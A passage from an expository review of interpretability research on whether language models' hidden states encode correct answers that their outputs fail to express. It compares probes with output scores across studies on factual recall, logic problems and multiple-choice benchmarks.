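Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. By likelihood, "Volvo" beats "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but loses to "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" comes last and beats nothing, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. By the verification score, "Volvo Buses" beats two incorrect answers and ties with "BMW Group", which does not count, and "Volvo" beats one. K is then 3/6, or 0.5. The probe ranks both correct answers above all three incorrect ones, so its K is 1. (The original example has a fourth incorrect answer, Stellantis, which changes the values to 3/8, 5/8 and 8/8.)

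K can be 1 even when the scores are very low. The probe is meant to output the probability that an answer is correct, but it gives "Volvo" only 0.080 and every answer less than 0.5. A method that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also have a K of 1 here, so the example shows how the measure works but is poor evidence that Gemma knows who made the bus.

### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all trained to follow instructions. For each model they used about 1,700 questions derived from the Wikidata database. The questions asked whom a person is married to, who wrote a work, which company made a product, or which record label represents a musician. The researchers chose these four relations because the answers are clear and hard to guess.

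Each model first answered using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. It then gave 1,000 more answers, sampled according to its probabilities. For 64 per cent of questions, these answers did not include the database's answer, so the researchers added it.

Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared each candidate with the database's answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. Exact text matching would have missed at least 60 per cent of the correct answers, because they are often worded differently from the database's answer. The researchers checked 1,080 labels by hand and estimated that more than 99 per cent of all labels were right. They left out questions for which every sampled answer was correct, since these had no incorrect answer to compare with a correct one.

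They compared three external scores: likelihood, likelihood adjusted for answer length, and the verification score. They also tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, but dropped this because it worked badly. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden states as it processes the question and a candidate answer.

The probe had a higher average K than any of the external scores for all three models and all four relations, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, as with a K of 0.7 compared with 0.5. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

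The verification score was always the best external score, and Llama's gap was small because this score did especially well with it. Much of what likelihood misses in Llama therefore appears in its output when it is asked whether an answer is correct. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, so a score better than these three could still reduce or close the gap.

A higher K does not necessarily make a model much more useful. The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when different methods choose one of the sampled answers. The last row shows how often the sampled answers included a correct one.

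| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Perfect choice | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved on the greedy answer by 2.5 percentage points on average. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point. K counts every pair, including pairs far down the ranking, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first. The table also omits the verification score, the strongest external score compared with the probe.

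### Correct answers that the model never gives

For 56 per cent of the questions, none of the sampled answers was correct. But on 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the database's answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2 per cent if the answer's likelihood must also be below 0.01. Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of your tongue.

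Adding the database's answer to the candidates whenever it was missing raised accuracy from 23.7 to 32.0 per cent, so the probe can pick out some correct answers that the model did not generate. Sampling more answers would be a very inefficient way to get this improvement, because the model gives the missing ones such low probabilities.

Some of these cases may have another explanation. The researchers trained the probe on correct answers that matched the database's wording and on more erratic incorrect answers, sampled at a high temperature. The probe could therefore have learned to give higher scores to answers that look like database entries. This would have raised the scores of the answers that the researchers added at test time, which came from the same database. The studies of code had a similar problem with authorship.

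Adding incorrect answers from the database, such as other people's spouses, would test this explanation. If the probe still ranked the correct spouse first, wording alone could not explain its success. The explanation applies less to the results in the previous table, where the probe chose among answers the model had written itself.

### Could the probe have learned the facts itself?

A probe is trained on labelled answers, so researchers have to make sure that it doesn't learn facts from them that help it on the test. If the training data showed that Anna is married to Ben, for example, the probe might use this on a test question about who Ben is married to. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training question that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa.

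The probe is probably too small to have supplied many facts itself. It is a linear classifier trained on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. It cannot look up the author of a book that was absent from its training data. Halving the number of training questions barely changed its performance, as one would expect if it were learning a general pattern instead of collecting facts.

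The probe could still have learned which answers are often correct. One record label represents many musicians and one company makes many products, so the same answer can be correct in both the training and the test questions, even after repeated questions are removed. But the probe also beat the external scores on questions about marriages, and learning common answers can't explain that result because one person is rarely the right answer to several of those questions.

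The choice of training examples also affects what a probe learns. If researchers label a model's answers to many questions, the correct answers will mostly be about subjects the model has learned well and the incorrect ones about subjects it hasn't, so the probe may learn to recognise familiar subjects instead of correct answers. To reduce this risk, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, and sampled until it also gave an incorrect answer to each one. This should teach the probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, though the researchers did not test whether other training data would have worked worse.

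Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a different control. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. If the other model's hidden states work equally well, predicting correctness doesn't require information specific to the model giving the answers. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

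Over all questions, a model's own hidden states were in most cases little or no better than another model's for predicting whether it would answer correctly. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that the other would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On the factual ones, a model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage of about 5 per cent, but on mathematics problems they had none.

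These probes read only the question, so they could not evaluate particular answers as Gekhman and colleagues' probe did. Still, the results suggest that hidden states contain some information about a model's own store of facts, beyond what makes a question easy or hard for models in general. The probes showed no advantage in mathematics, so the findings on facts may not extend to code, where a model usually has to work out whether a program works rather than remember it.

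### Earlier evidence from the answer tokens

Gekhman and colleagues built on *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), in which Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes to detect errors in a model's answers. The signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Volvo Buses" in the reply "The bus was made by Volvo Buses, a Swedish company". A probe that reads only the end of the reply can miss part of the signal, so earlier studies may have underestimated how much information the hidden states contain.

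Orgad and colleagues also had models answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose among the answers. The probe sometimes picked the right answer even when the model rarely gave it. The researchers concluded that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently give an incorrect one.

Using a probe to choose answers did not work equally well for every model. It brought no overall improvement for the pretrained version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. This is a single result, but Burns and colleagues' explanation is about pretrained models like this one. The models in Gekhman and colleagues' study had all received instruction training, so the study's 40 per cent gap does not show how much knowledge a model fails to state after pretraining alone.

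The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most of the transferred probes did no better than scores calculated from the model's output probabilities. Transfer worked better between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers therefore argue that models encode truthfulness in several ways, each tied to a type of task. Such encodings would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a representation of belief work across different subjects.

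### Tracing facts to the training text

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have encountered the fact. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) addressed this possibility by using OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published all the training text. They searched the text for the names of people, places and other subjects, then wrote multiple-choice questions about subjects that appear very often and subjects that appear only once. They also collected questions about events after the models' release in March 2025.

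Their main result is that the 7-billion-parameter model encodes rare facts "with high separability (84%)" but expresses only 54 per cent of them. The 54 per cent is the model's accuracy, but the 84 per cent is the average score that a probe gave to correct answers. A probe that scored every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would produce the same figure.

The study also includes a fairer comparison, with another probe that scores all four options and picks the highest. The table shows the percentage of questions the model and this probe each answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%. The bottom two rows cover events after the models' release.

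| Questions | 7B model | 7B probe | 13B model | 13B probe | 32B model | 32B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subjects | 86.5 | 90.8 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Subjects that appear once | 53.6 | 75.7 | 60.9 | 77.5 | 68.2 | 79.4 |
| Recent events, from Wikipedia | 47.5 | 67.1 | 52.6 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 75.0 |
| Recent events, from a news quiz | 24.6 | 37.6 | 32.0 | 43.4 | 41.8 | 45.6 |

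On subjects that appear once, the probe outperformed the 7B model by 22 percentage points and the 32B model by 11. The smaller gap for the 32B model suggests that larger models are better at expressing the rare facts they have learned. Ye and colleagues take these results as evidence that smaller models store rare facts but fail to retrieve them.

The results on questions about recent events weaken this interpretation, because they show that a probe can do much better than the model without reading out a stored fact. The models could not have read about these events, yet on the questions from Wikipedia the probe outscored them by 20, 22 and 14 points, about as much as on rare facts. Ye and colleagues note that some of these questions may be answerable from older knowledge. The correct options may also sound more plausible than the others or differ from them in style, and a trained probe could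 learn to detect this.

The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage. Its accuracy is an average over 11 answers to each question, ten of them sampled at random, while the probe makes a single choice based on its highest score. On rare subjects, only 74 per cent of the 7B model's answers to a question matched its most frequent answer, on average. Some of the others were probably random departures from a correct answer. Scoring the model on its most frequent answer would have made the comparison fairer.

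*LUMOS* therefore provides only weak evidence that models have hidden knowledge. Its method could provide much stronger evidence if the probe's lead were large for facts in the training text and disappeared for facts absent from it. The news-quiz questions showed this pattern only in part.

### The same fact in different words

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, studied what happens inside a model when someone asks for the same fact in different ways. They varied the wording, format, context and language of 4,411 questions about facts and mathematics to produce 76,766 prompts. They gave these to 16 models from four families and recorded the hidden states just before each answer.

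Changing the language, for example, moves the hidden states for all questions in a similar way. The researchers removed this shared movement and measured how far each question's hidden state still moved:

relative distance = remaining movement / typical distance between two different questions of the same type

stability = 1 / (1 + relative distance)

Stability is 1 if the hidden state doesn't move and 0.5 if it moves as far as the typical distance between two questions.

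Models often answered a question correctly in its original form but incorrectly in another. After a change of context or language, one model said that the Mexican municipality of Acolman was in Pakistan and that the Nickelodeon television series *Zoey 101* was on MTV. When Qwen2.5 7B answered the original question correctly, its accuracy on other versions was 83.8 per cent if its hidden states were highly stable and 66.3 per cent if their stability was low. Larger and more accurate models did not always have more stable hidden states.

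Shi and colleagues also replaced the hidden state from a changed question with the hidden state from the original question. When they did this in the last quarter of the layers, the model gave the right answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when the replacement came from a different question of the same type. But late hidden states at this position largely determine the next token, so the replacement may do little more than copy the answer the model was about to give to the original question.

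None of these tests compares an internal ranking of answers with an external one, so the study neither confirms nor refutes hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it. It does show that a model can fail to state a fact under one prompt and state it under another. Gekhman and colleagues' full definition accounts for this by averaging K over every way of asking a question, but their experiment used one wording per question to save computation. Other wordings might have revealed some of the knowledge they counted as hidden.

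Failures of this kind also occur in much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in its benchmark. Many errors that looked like missing knowledge were failures to recall a fact, and the models recalled a substantial share of these facts when they reasoned before answering. This evidence comes from the models' responses, so it covers only facts that a model can state under some conditions and excludes any that only a probe can find.

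## Is the knowledge really missing from the model's output?

Much of the knowledge is often present in the model's output scores. A model that writes "YES" to every question shows no knowledge in its answers, but it may still give "YES" a higher score when "YES" is right. In a controlled test on logic problems, the output scores held most of the information that a probe could find. On rare facts, though, a probe has done better than every output score researchers compared it with.

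### Answers, scores and hidden states

When a model answers a yes–no question, we can look for knowledge in the written answer, the output scores, or the hidden states. The written answer holds the least information, since it is only one of two words. The model chooses it using the output scores, one number for every token in the vocabulary, which it converts into probabilities. It computes those scores from the hidden states, which hold the most information.

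The model calculates each token's score by multiplying the final hidden state h by a vector w that belongs to that token. The margin is therefore

margin = score(YES) − score(NO) = (w_YES − w_NO)·h

A model that picks the more probable of the two words answers YES whenever the margin is above 0. The margin depends on only one direction in the space of hidden states, called the readout direction, and the answer keeps only the margin's sign. Both steps, from hidden state to margin and from margin to answer, can lose information but cannot add any.

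Whether a model "knows more than it says" depends on whether "says" covers only the text it writes or also the scores it assigns to possible next tokens. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimates economic statistics more accurately than the language model does in its written answers. The text therefore lacks some information that the hidden states contain, but the output scores may still contain it.

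Information that is missing from the YES–NO margin may still be present in the scores of other tokens. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) tested three models that process both images and text by showing them pictures and asking whether a certain object was present. From the hidden states, probes could read nearly everything the researchers tested for, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. The scores for "Yes" and "No" mostly revealed things that affect the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. With the scores of more tokens, probes could also read the size and material of the object asked about.

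### Three reasons for answering at chance

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a model's yes–no answers may be no better than guessing.

The threshold may be in the wrong place. Suppose a model has to judge six conclusions, and its margins are 5, 6 and 7 for the valid ones and 2, 3 and 4 for the invalid ones. All six are above the threshold of 0, so the model answers YES every time and is right half the time. Every valid conclusion has a higher margin than every invalid one, so the AUC is 1. Moving the threshold to 4.5 makes all six answers correct. Villuri and colleagues measure this offset as the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins, which here is 4.5/1.71, or about 2.6.

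The readout direction may miss information that is in the hidden state. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the margin is the first. Two valid conclusions have the states (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two invalid ones have (3, −1) and (5, −1). The margins are 3 and 5 in both groups, so no threshold on the margin can separate the groups, but a probe that reads the second number separates them perfectly.

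Alternatively, the model may contain no information about correctness, in which case neither the margin nor a probe does much better than chance. But a near-chance result shows only that a linear probe cannot find any such information.

Changing one number can correct a misplaced threshold, and so can a prompt that shifts the margins. Someone who only wants the best of several candidates doesn't need either fix, because they can pick the candidate with the highest margin. If the readout direction misses the information, people need access to the hidden states, or at least a different way of asking the model. If the model doesn't have the information, none of these changes will help.

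### 1,200 logical conclusions

Villuri and colleagues used 600 sets of premises, made by writing out 30 patterns of logical deduction on 20 topics each. They paired each set with its true conclusion and with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning, usually a negation. They asked the model whether each conclusion followed, allowing only YES or NO as an answer.

Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time, but its margins had an AUC of 0.887. Probes trained on 29 of the patterns and tested on the remaining one, with each pattern held out in turn, had an AUC of 0.964. A baseline that measured how many words the conclusion shared with the premises reached only 0.759.

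All the margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 patterns and applied it to the thirtieth, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 per cent. The median margin worked equally well as a threshold and needed no labels, but only because they knew that half the conclusions were valid. People rarely know in advance what share of a model's programs work, so they would need some labelled examples to set the threshold.

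Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4 per cent. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to 0 but hardly changed the AUC, which went from 0.880 to 0.893 on the conclusions used for this comparison. They seem to have corrected the threshold more than they improved the model's logic. Letting the model reason before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2 per cent, which suggests that the model used the reasoning to work out something that the margin did not contain.

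The next table compares three sizes of Qwen3. The first three rows give accuracy in per cent.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Higher-scoring of YES and NO | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 and then 0.008 in the larger ones. The 8B model's written answers are worse than the 4B model's for an unrelated reason: 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

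A probe that is only slightly more accurate than the model can still correct some of its errors. The 4B model misjudged 82 conclusions, and the probe got 52 of them right. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0 per cent, compared with the model's 93.2, so it must also have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model got right.

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples, while the margin had no training. Part of the probe's lead may therefore come from the labels rather than from information missing from the output. But the hidden states may also contain information that a linear probe cannot extract.

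### An older problem with prompted answers

Researchers already knew that language models favour some answers whatever the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 tended to give answers that appeared near the end of the prompt or were common in its training text. They measured this bias by replacing the question with a placeholder such as "N/A", then adjusted the model's probabilities so that every answer was equally likely for the placeholder.

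Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2 when the question is "N/A", and gives "Yes" 0.7 and "No" 0.3 for a real question. Dividing each answer's probability for the real question by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.875 for "Yes" and 1.5 for "No", so the corrected answer is "No". Corrections of this kind raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later refinements, including one that replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts.

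Using empty questions to correct for Qwen3-0.6B's bias toward YES hardly worked on the logic problems. It raised accuracy only to 55.9 per cent, and the estimated bias varied a lot with the choice of placeholder. The bias apparently depends on the question containing a real conclusion.

How well the output reflects the model's knowledge also depends on the wording of the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from 0, with a rank correlation of −0.93. In the other 30, the model had to answer with an arbitrary letter, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. In one of these, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it nearly always ranked invalid conclusions above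 valid ones. No threshold can correct that, but swapping the two letters would give an AUC of 0.97, so the information was in the output but attached to the wrong letter.

The preference for YES does not come from instruction training. The pretrained version of the 0.6B model also answered YES almost every time. Its average margin was 2.6 standard deviations above 0, and its AUC was 0.91. The pretrained 4B model had hardly any offset and was right 91.4 per cent of the time. These results bear on Burns and colleagues' explanation, which is about pretrained models. They suggest that a pretrained model's output can rank conclusions well even when its answers look like guesses. Villuri and colleagues report only output measures for these versions, so the results do not show whether the hidden states contain more information.

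Misplaced thresholds seem to affect judgements of code as well. In Campos and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b was too strict about its own programs on one benchmark, and Qwen3-Coder was too lenient on another. A different threshold would correct both errors, but it would not help Qwen3-Coder rank programs for the same problem, which it did poorly.

### Removing the premises

A conclusion can sound false even to someone who has not read the premises. To measure how much this helped the probes, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt and trained new ones. These had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the prompt included the right premises and 0.828 when it included premises from a different problem. Much of the signal that seemed to show the model checking a deduction was therefore a response to the conclusion alone.

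The size of this effect depends on how the researchers made the conclusion false. For negated conclusions, probes reached an AUC of 0.933 without any premises, perhaps because negated sentences often sound odd. Other false conclusions swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, so the words stayed the same and the sentence still read naturally. For these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model does seem to compare conclusions with premises, and the evidence is clearest where the wording alone is a poor guide to correctness. Villuri and colleagues describe this control only for probes, so it is unclear how much of the margin's 0.887 also comes from plausibility.

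The next task was designed so that plausibility could not help. An ant moves around a grid, for example three units left and then two units up, and the model must classify a given final position as correct or incorrect. Every incorrect position is the correct endpoint of some other path, so a probe given only the position scores exactly 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to find. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin captured more than four fifths of the probe's lead over chance on the logic problems (0.387 of 0.464), but less than half on these short paths (0.087 of 0.204), so most of the little information the probe found was missing from the margin. Villuri and colleagues present the short paths as a small-scale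 version of the logic result, but the conclusion that the output holds nearly all the information does not apply to this task.

The 1.7B model did better on the grid. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5 to 70.9 per cent.

### When models write their own answers

In most studies of latent knowledge, the model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is right. Villuri and colleagues also did this, having models write conclusions instead of judging them. Their baseline used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

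When the answers were labelled by keyword matching, the surface baseline had an AUC of 0.870 on unfamiliar problems, slightly better than the probe's 0.856. Two strong language models then judged the answers instead. With these better labels, the baseline for the 4B model reached 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probe reached 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the probe with the baseline did not improve on the baseline alone. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which a reader can recognise without knowing the right answer.

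Keyword matching labelled 15.7 per cent of the answers as strictly correct, while the judges labelled 5.5 per cent that way. A keyword label depends on the visible text, so any probe that responds to that text can predict the label, even on new problems. Probes trained on such labels can therefore look successful without detecting correctness.

Villuri and colleagues also tested probes on the hidden state just before the answer. A baseline using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat all of these probes on unfamiliar problems. Similarly, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that word counts predicted success at programming tasks nearly as well as probes did.

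These results weaken many earlier claims, because a study that compares a probe only with chance, or with a single output score, cannot rule out that the probe is detecting information already visible in the output. *PARALLAX* (2026) found a related problem in datasets of true and false answers used to test error detectors. The way some of these datasets were built had inflated AUCs by up to 0.43, and without this inflation most of the detectors did little better than chance.

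These results do not refute the earlier claims, though. When a baseline matches a probe on one task, that task cannot reveal latent knowledge, but the model may still have it. Errors are also easier for a surface baseline to detect when small models write fragments, whereas larger models make errors in complete, fluent sentences. In Bui and colleagues' study of code, classifiers using hidden states beat classifiers using the program text. Even in *PARALLAX*, trained probes reached an AUC of 0.91 on one dataset.

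Probes can also predict correctness better than simple measures of difficulty do. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used probes to separate questions a model can answer from questions it cannot, before the model had written anything. The probes' AUCs for three models were between 0.89 and 0.95, compared with at most 0.58 for the length of the question and 0.60 for the popularity of its subject. The test left out questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time, which made the separation easier.

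A better approach is to measure what hidden states add to the other signals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a combined baseline on the prompt, the visible answer, the output scores and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added the hidden states and measured the change in AUC for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

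| Task | Model | Hidden states alone | Combined baseline | Baseline plus hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling codes | Qwen | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Recalling codes | Llama | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 |

In the recall task, the models had to give the catalogue codes of security weaknesses and attack techniques, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that does not exist. The hidden states added only 0.002 to the baseline's AUC, even though their AUC of 0.944 might look like strong evidence of latent knowledge. The baseline had an unusual advantage in this task because the same invented codes could appear in both the training and the test data. In the multiple-choice task, the hidden states added more, 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. The Llama gain fell to 0.039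 when the baseline included the model's full reply instead of only the option it chose. The remaining gain came from information that these output measures did not capture.

### Knowledge and prediction in multiple-choice questions

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained two probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model and its knowledge probe answered correctly.

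| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Its probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Its probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 76.3 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8 | 50.3 | 32.6 | 36.6 |
| MMLU STEM (science and technology) | 65.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 90.9 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

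The gap is large for misconceptions and stereotypes, and nearly zero for science. To close it, Park and colleagues change the hidden state while the model runs. Let k be the knowledge probe's scores for the options, p the prediction probe's scores, and W the matrix whose columns are the prediction probe's weights. The new state is

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ cancels the matrices and adds k − p to the prediction scores, which changes them from p to k. This is the smallest change that has this effect. The method, called KAPPA, makes the model's predicted choice agree with the knowledge probe without changing anything else in the hidden state.

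A version with two extra settings to strengthen the effect raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to 73.5 per cent, and Qwen's from 58.8 to 64.1. When Qwen generated free-form answers, the gain was smaller, from 41.7 to 44.2 per cent.

Park and colleagues conclude that many errors come from a mismatch between what a model encodes and what it predicts. Villuri and colleagues ask how much of such a gap can be closed only with access to hidden states. Park and colleagues' main experiments do not test this, because they compare KAPPA with two other methods that use the model's internal computations, not with corrected output scores. In about half of the stereotype questions, for example, the right answer is that the text does not give enough information. Llama chose this option in only 13 to 27 per cent of cases, while the probes chose it in 38 to 51 per cent. Adding a fixed bonus to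 that option's score might close much of the gap without a probe.

Large gaps on TruthfulQA need particular caution. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Correctness Is a Direction* that a hidden-state direction beat answer probabilities by up to 52 percentage points on that benchmark. The paper has since been retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so this figure may no longer be its finding.

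One reported gap does not seem to come from a misplaced threshold. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They gave the models short texts that contradict common sense, such as one stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked about cause and effect. The models answered 35 to 53 per cent of the 80 questions correctly, while probes were right at least 96.9 per cent of the time. Rescaling the scores for "Yes" and "No" hardly helped. But when Qwen2.5 7B had to choose between two options, A and B, which stated the cause and effect in opposite orders, its accuracy rose from 26.3 to 98.8 per cent, so it could express the answer, though not in response to the original question.

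Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probes in this experiment may have relied partly on the format of the question. In a stricter test, which separated causes from correlations, the 14B model's probe and its ordinary answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them.

### Does the 40 per cent gap on facts conflict with this?

Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe ranked answers to factual questions a relative 40 per cent better than the best output score. By the same calculation, the probe's advantage on the logic problems was about 9 per cent for the 0.6B model and 1 per cent for the 8B model.

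Both studies compared probes with output scores, and Gekhman and colleagues' verification score is much like the YES–NO margin. They also ranked answers to the same question, and a threshold that is wrong by the same amount for every answer would not change the ranking, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain their gap. In Villuri and colleagues' terms, the cause would have to be a readout direction that misses some of the information.

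Differences in model size do not explain the disagreement, because the models in the factual study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, about the size at which the gap on logic problems almost vanished.

The tasks differ more. A logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, and the 8B model's margins were already so good that a probe could have added at most 0.020 to the AUC. The factual questions require memorised details, and the models answered only about a fifth of them correctly, which leaves much more room for a probe to do better. The short grid paths fit this pattern, since the model could only partly solve them and its margin missed most of the signal. Park and colleagues' science questions roughly fit it too. Their gaps were close to zero, and the questions cover widely taught material and list the options, while Gekhman and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess.

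The baselines also differ. Gekhman and colleagues compared a trained probe with one untrained output score at a time. A trained combination of output scores, like the one Li, Ma and Wang used, would have been a harder test. Ranking answers to the same question also removes only biases that affect all the answers equally. For instance, if a model tends to call any famous company "correct", famous wrong answers will still rank too high. Output scores alone might be enough to correct for that.

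The two findings can therefore both be right. In the logic experiment, a large gap between a probe and the model's answers came almost entirely from a misplaced threshold. A single threshold cannot explain the gap in the factual experiment, although better output baselines might remove some of the 40 per cent. That gap was also much larger for Gemma than for Llama, which suggests that how much knowledge stays hidden depends heavily on the model.

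For code, the evidence resembles the factual case more than the logic case. In Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the hidden-state direction ranked programs for the same task better than the output scores did, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain the difference, though who wrote the programs might. On HumanEval, Qwen's true/false score picked the correct program far less often than guessing would. A score that is wrong this reliably may still contain useful information about which program is right, as with the swapped letters in the logic test. A fairer test would compare the probe with a trained combination of output scores and visible features of the code.

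## Do probes read correctness, or something that usually goes with it?

A probe trained to separate correct answers from incorrect ones can learn any property that differs between the two groups. Correct answers tend to be plausible and to concern familiar subjects. The model usually endorses them when asked, and so would most people. If these properties coincide with correctness on nearly every item, a high AUC cannot show whether the probe detects correctness or one of them.

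The choice of test items makes this worse, because researchers need statements whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the true ones are usually also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on simple statements without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

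To find out which property a probe follows, researchers need items on which the properties disagree.

### Correct answers that the model rejects

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such items for one rival property, the model's opinion of its own answer. An answer is objectively correct if it matches the answer key. Crossing this with the model's self-judgement gives four kinds of answer:

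| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

An answer's correctness usually matches the model's own judgement of it, as in A and D. The two conflict in B, where the model judges a correct answer to be wrong, and in C, where it judges a wrong answer to be correct. A probe that detects correctness should score B above C, while one that detects the model's judgement should do the reverse.

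Lu averaged the hidden states for each kind of answer, written μ, and calculated three directions:

mixed direction = μA − μD

self-judgement direction = ½ × [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)]

correctness direction = ½ × [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)]

The self-judgement direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, computed separately for correct and wrong answers and then averaged. The correctness direction is the difference between correct and wrong answers, computed separately for endorsed and rejected answers and then averaged. The two add up to the mixed direction.

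Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the averages are (1, 4) for A, (1, −2) for B, (−1, 2) for C and (−1, −4) for D. The first number alone identifies the correct answers, while the second mostly tracks which answers the model endorses. The mixed direction is (2, 8). It gives B a score of 2×1 + 8×(−2) = −14 and C a score of 14, so the wrong answer that the model endorses scores higher than the correct answer that it doesn't.

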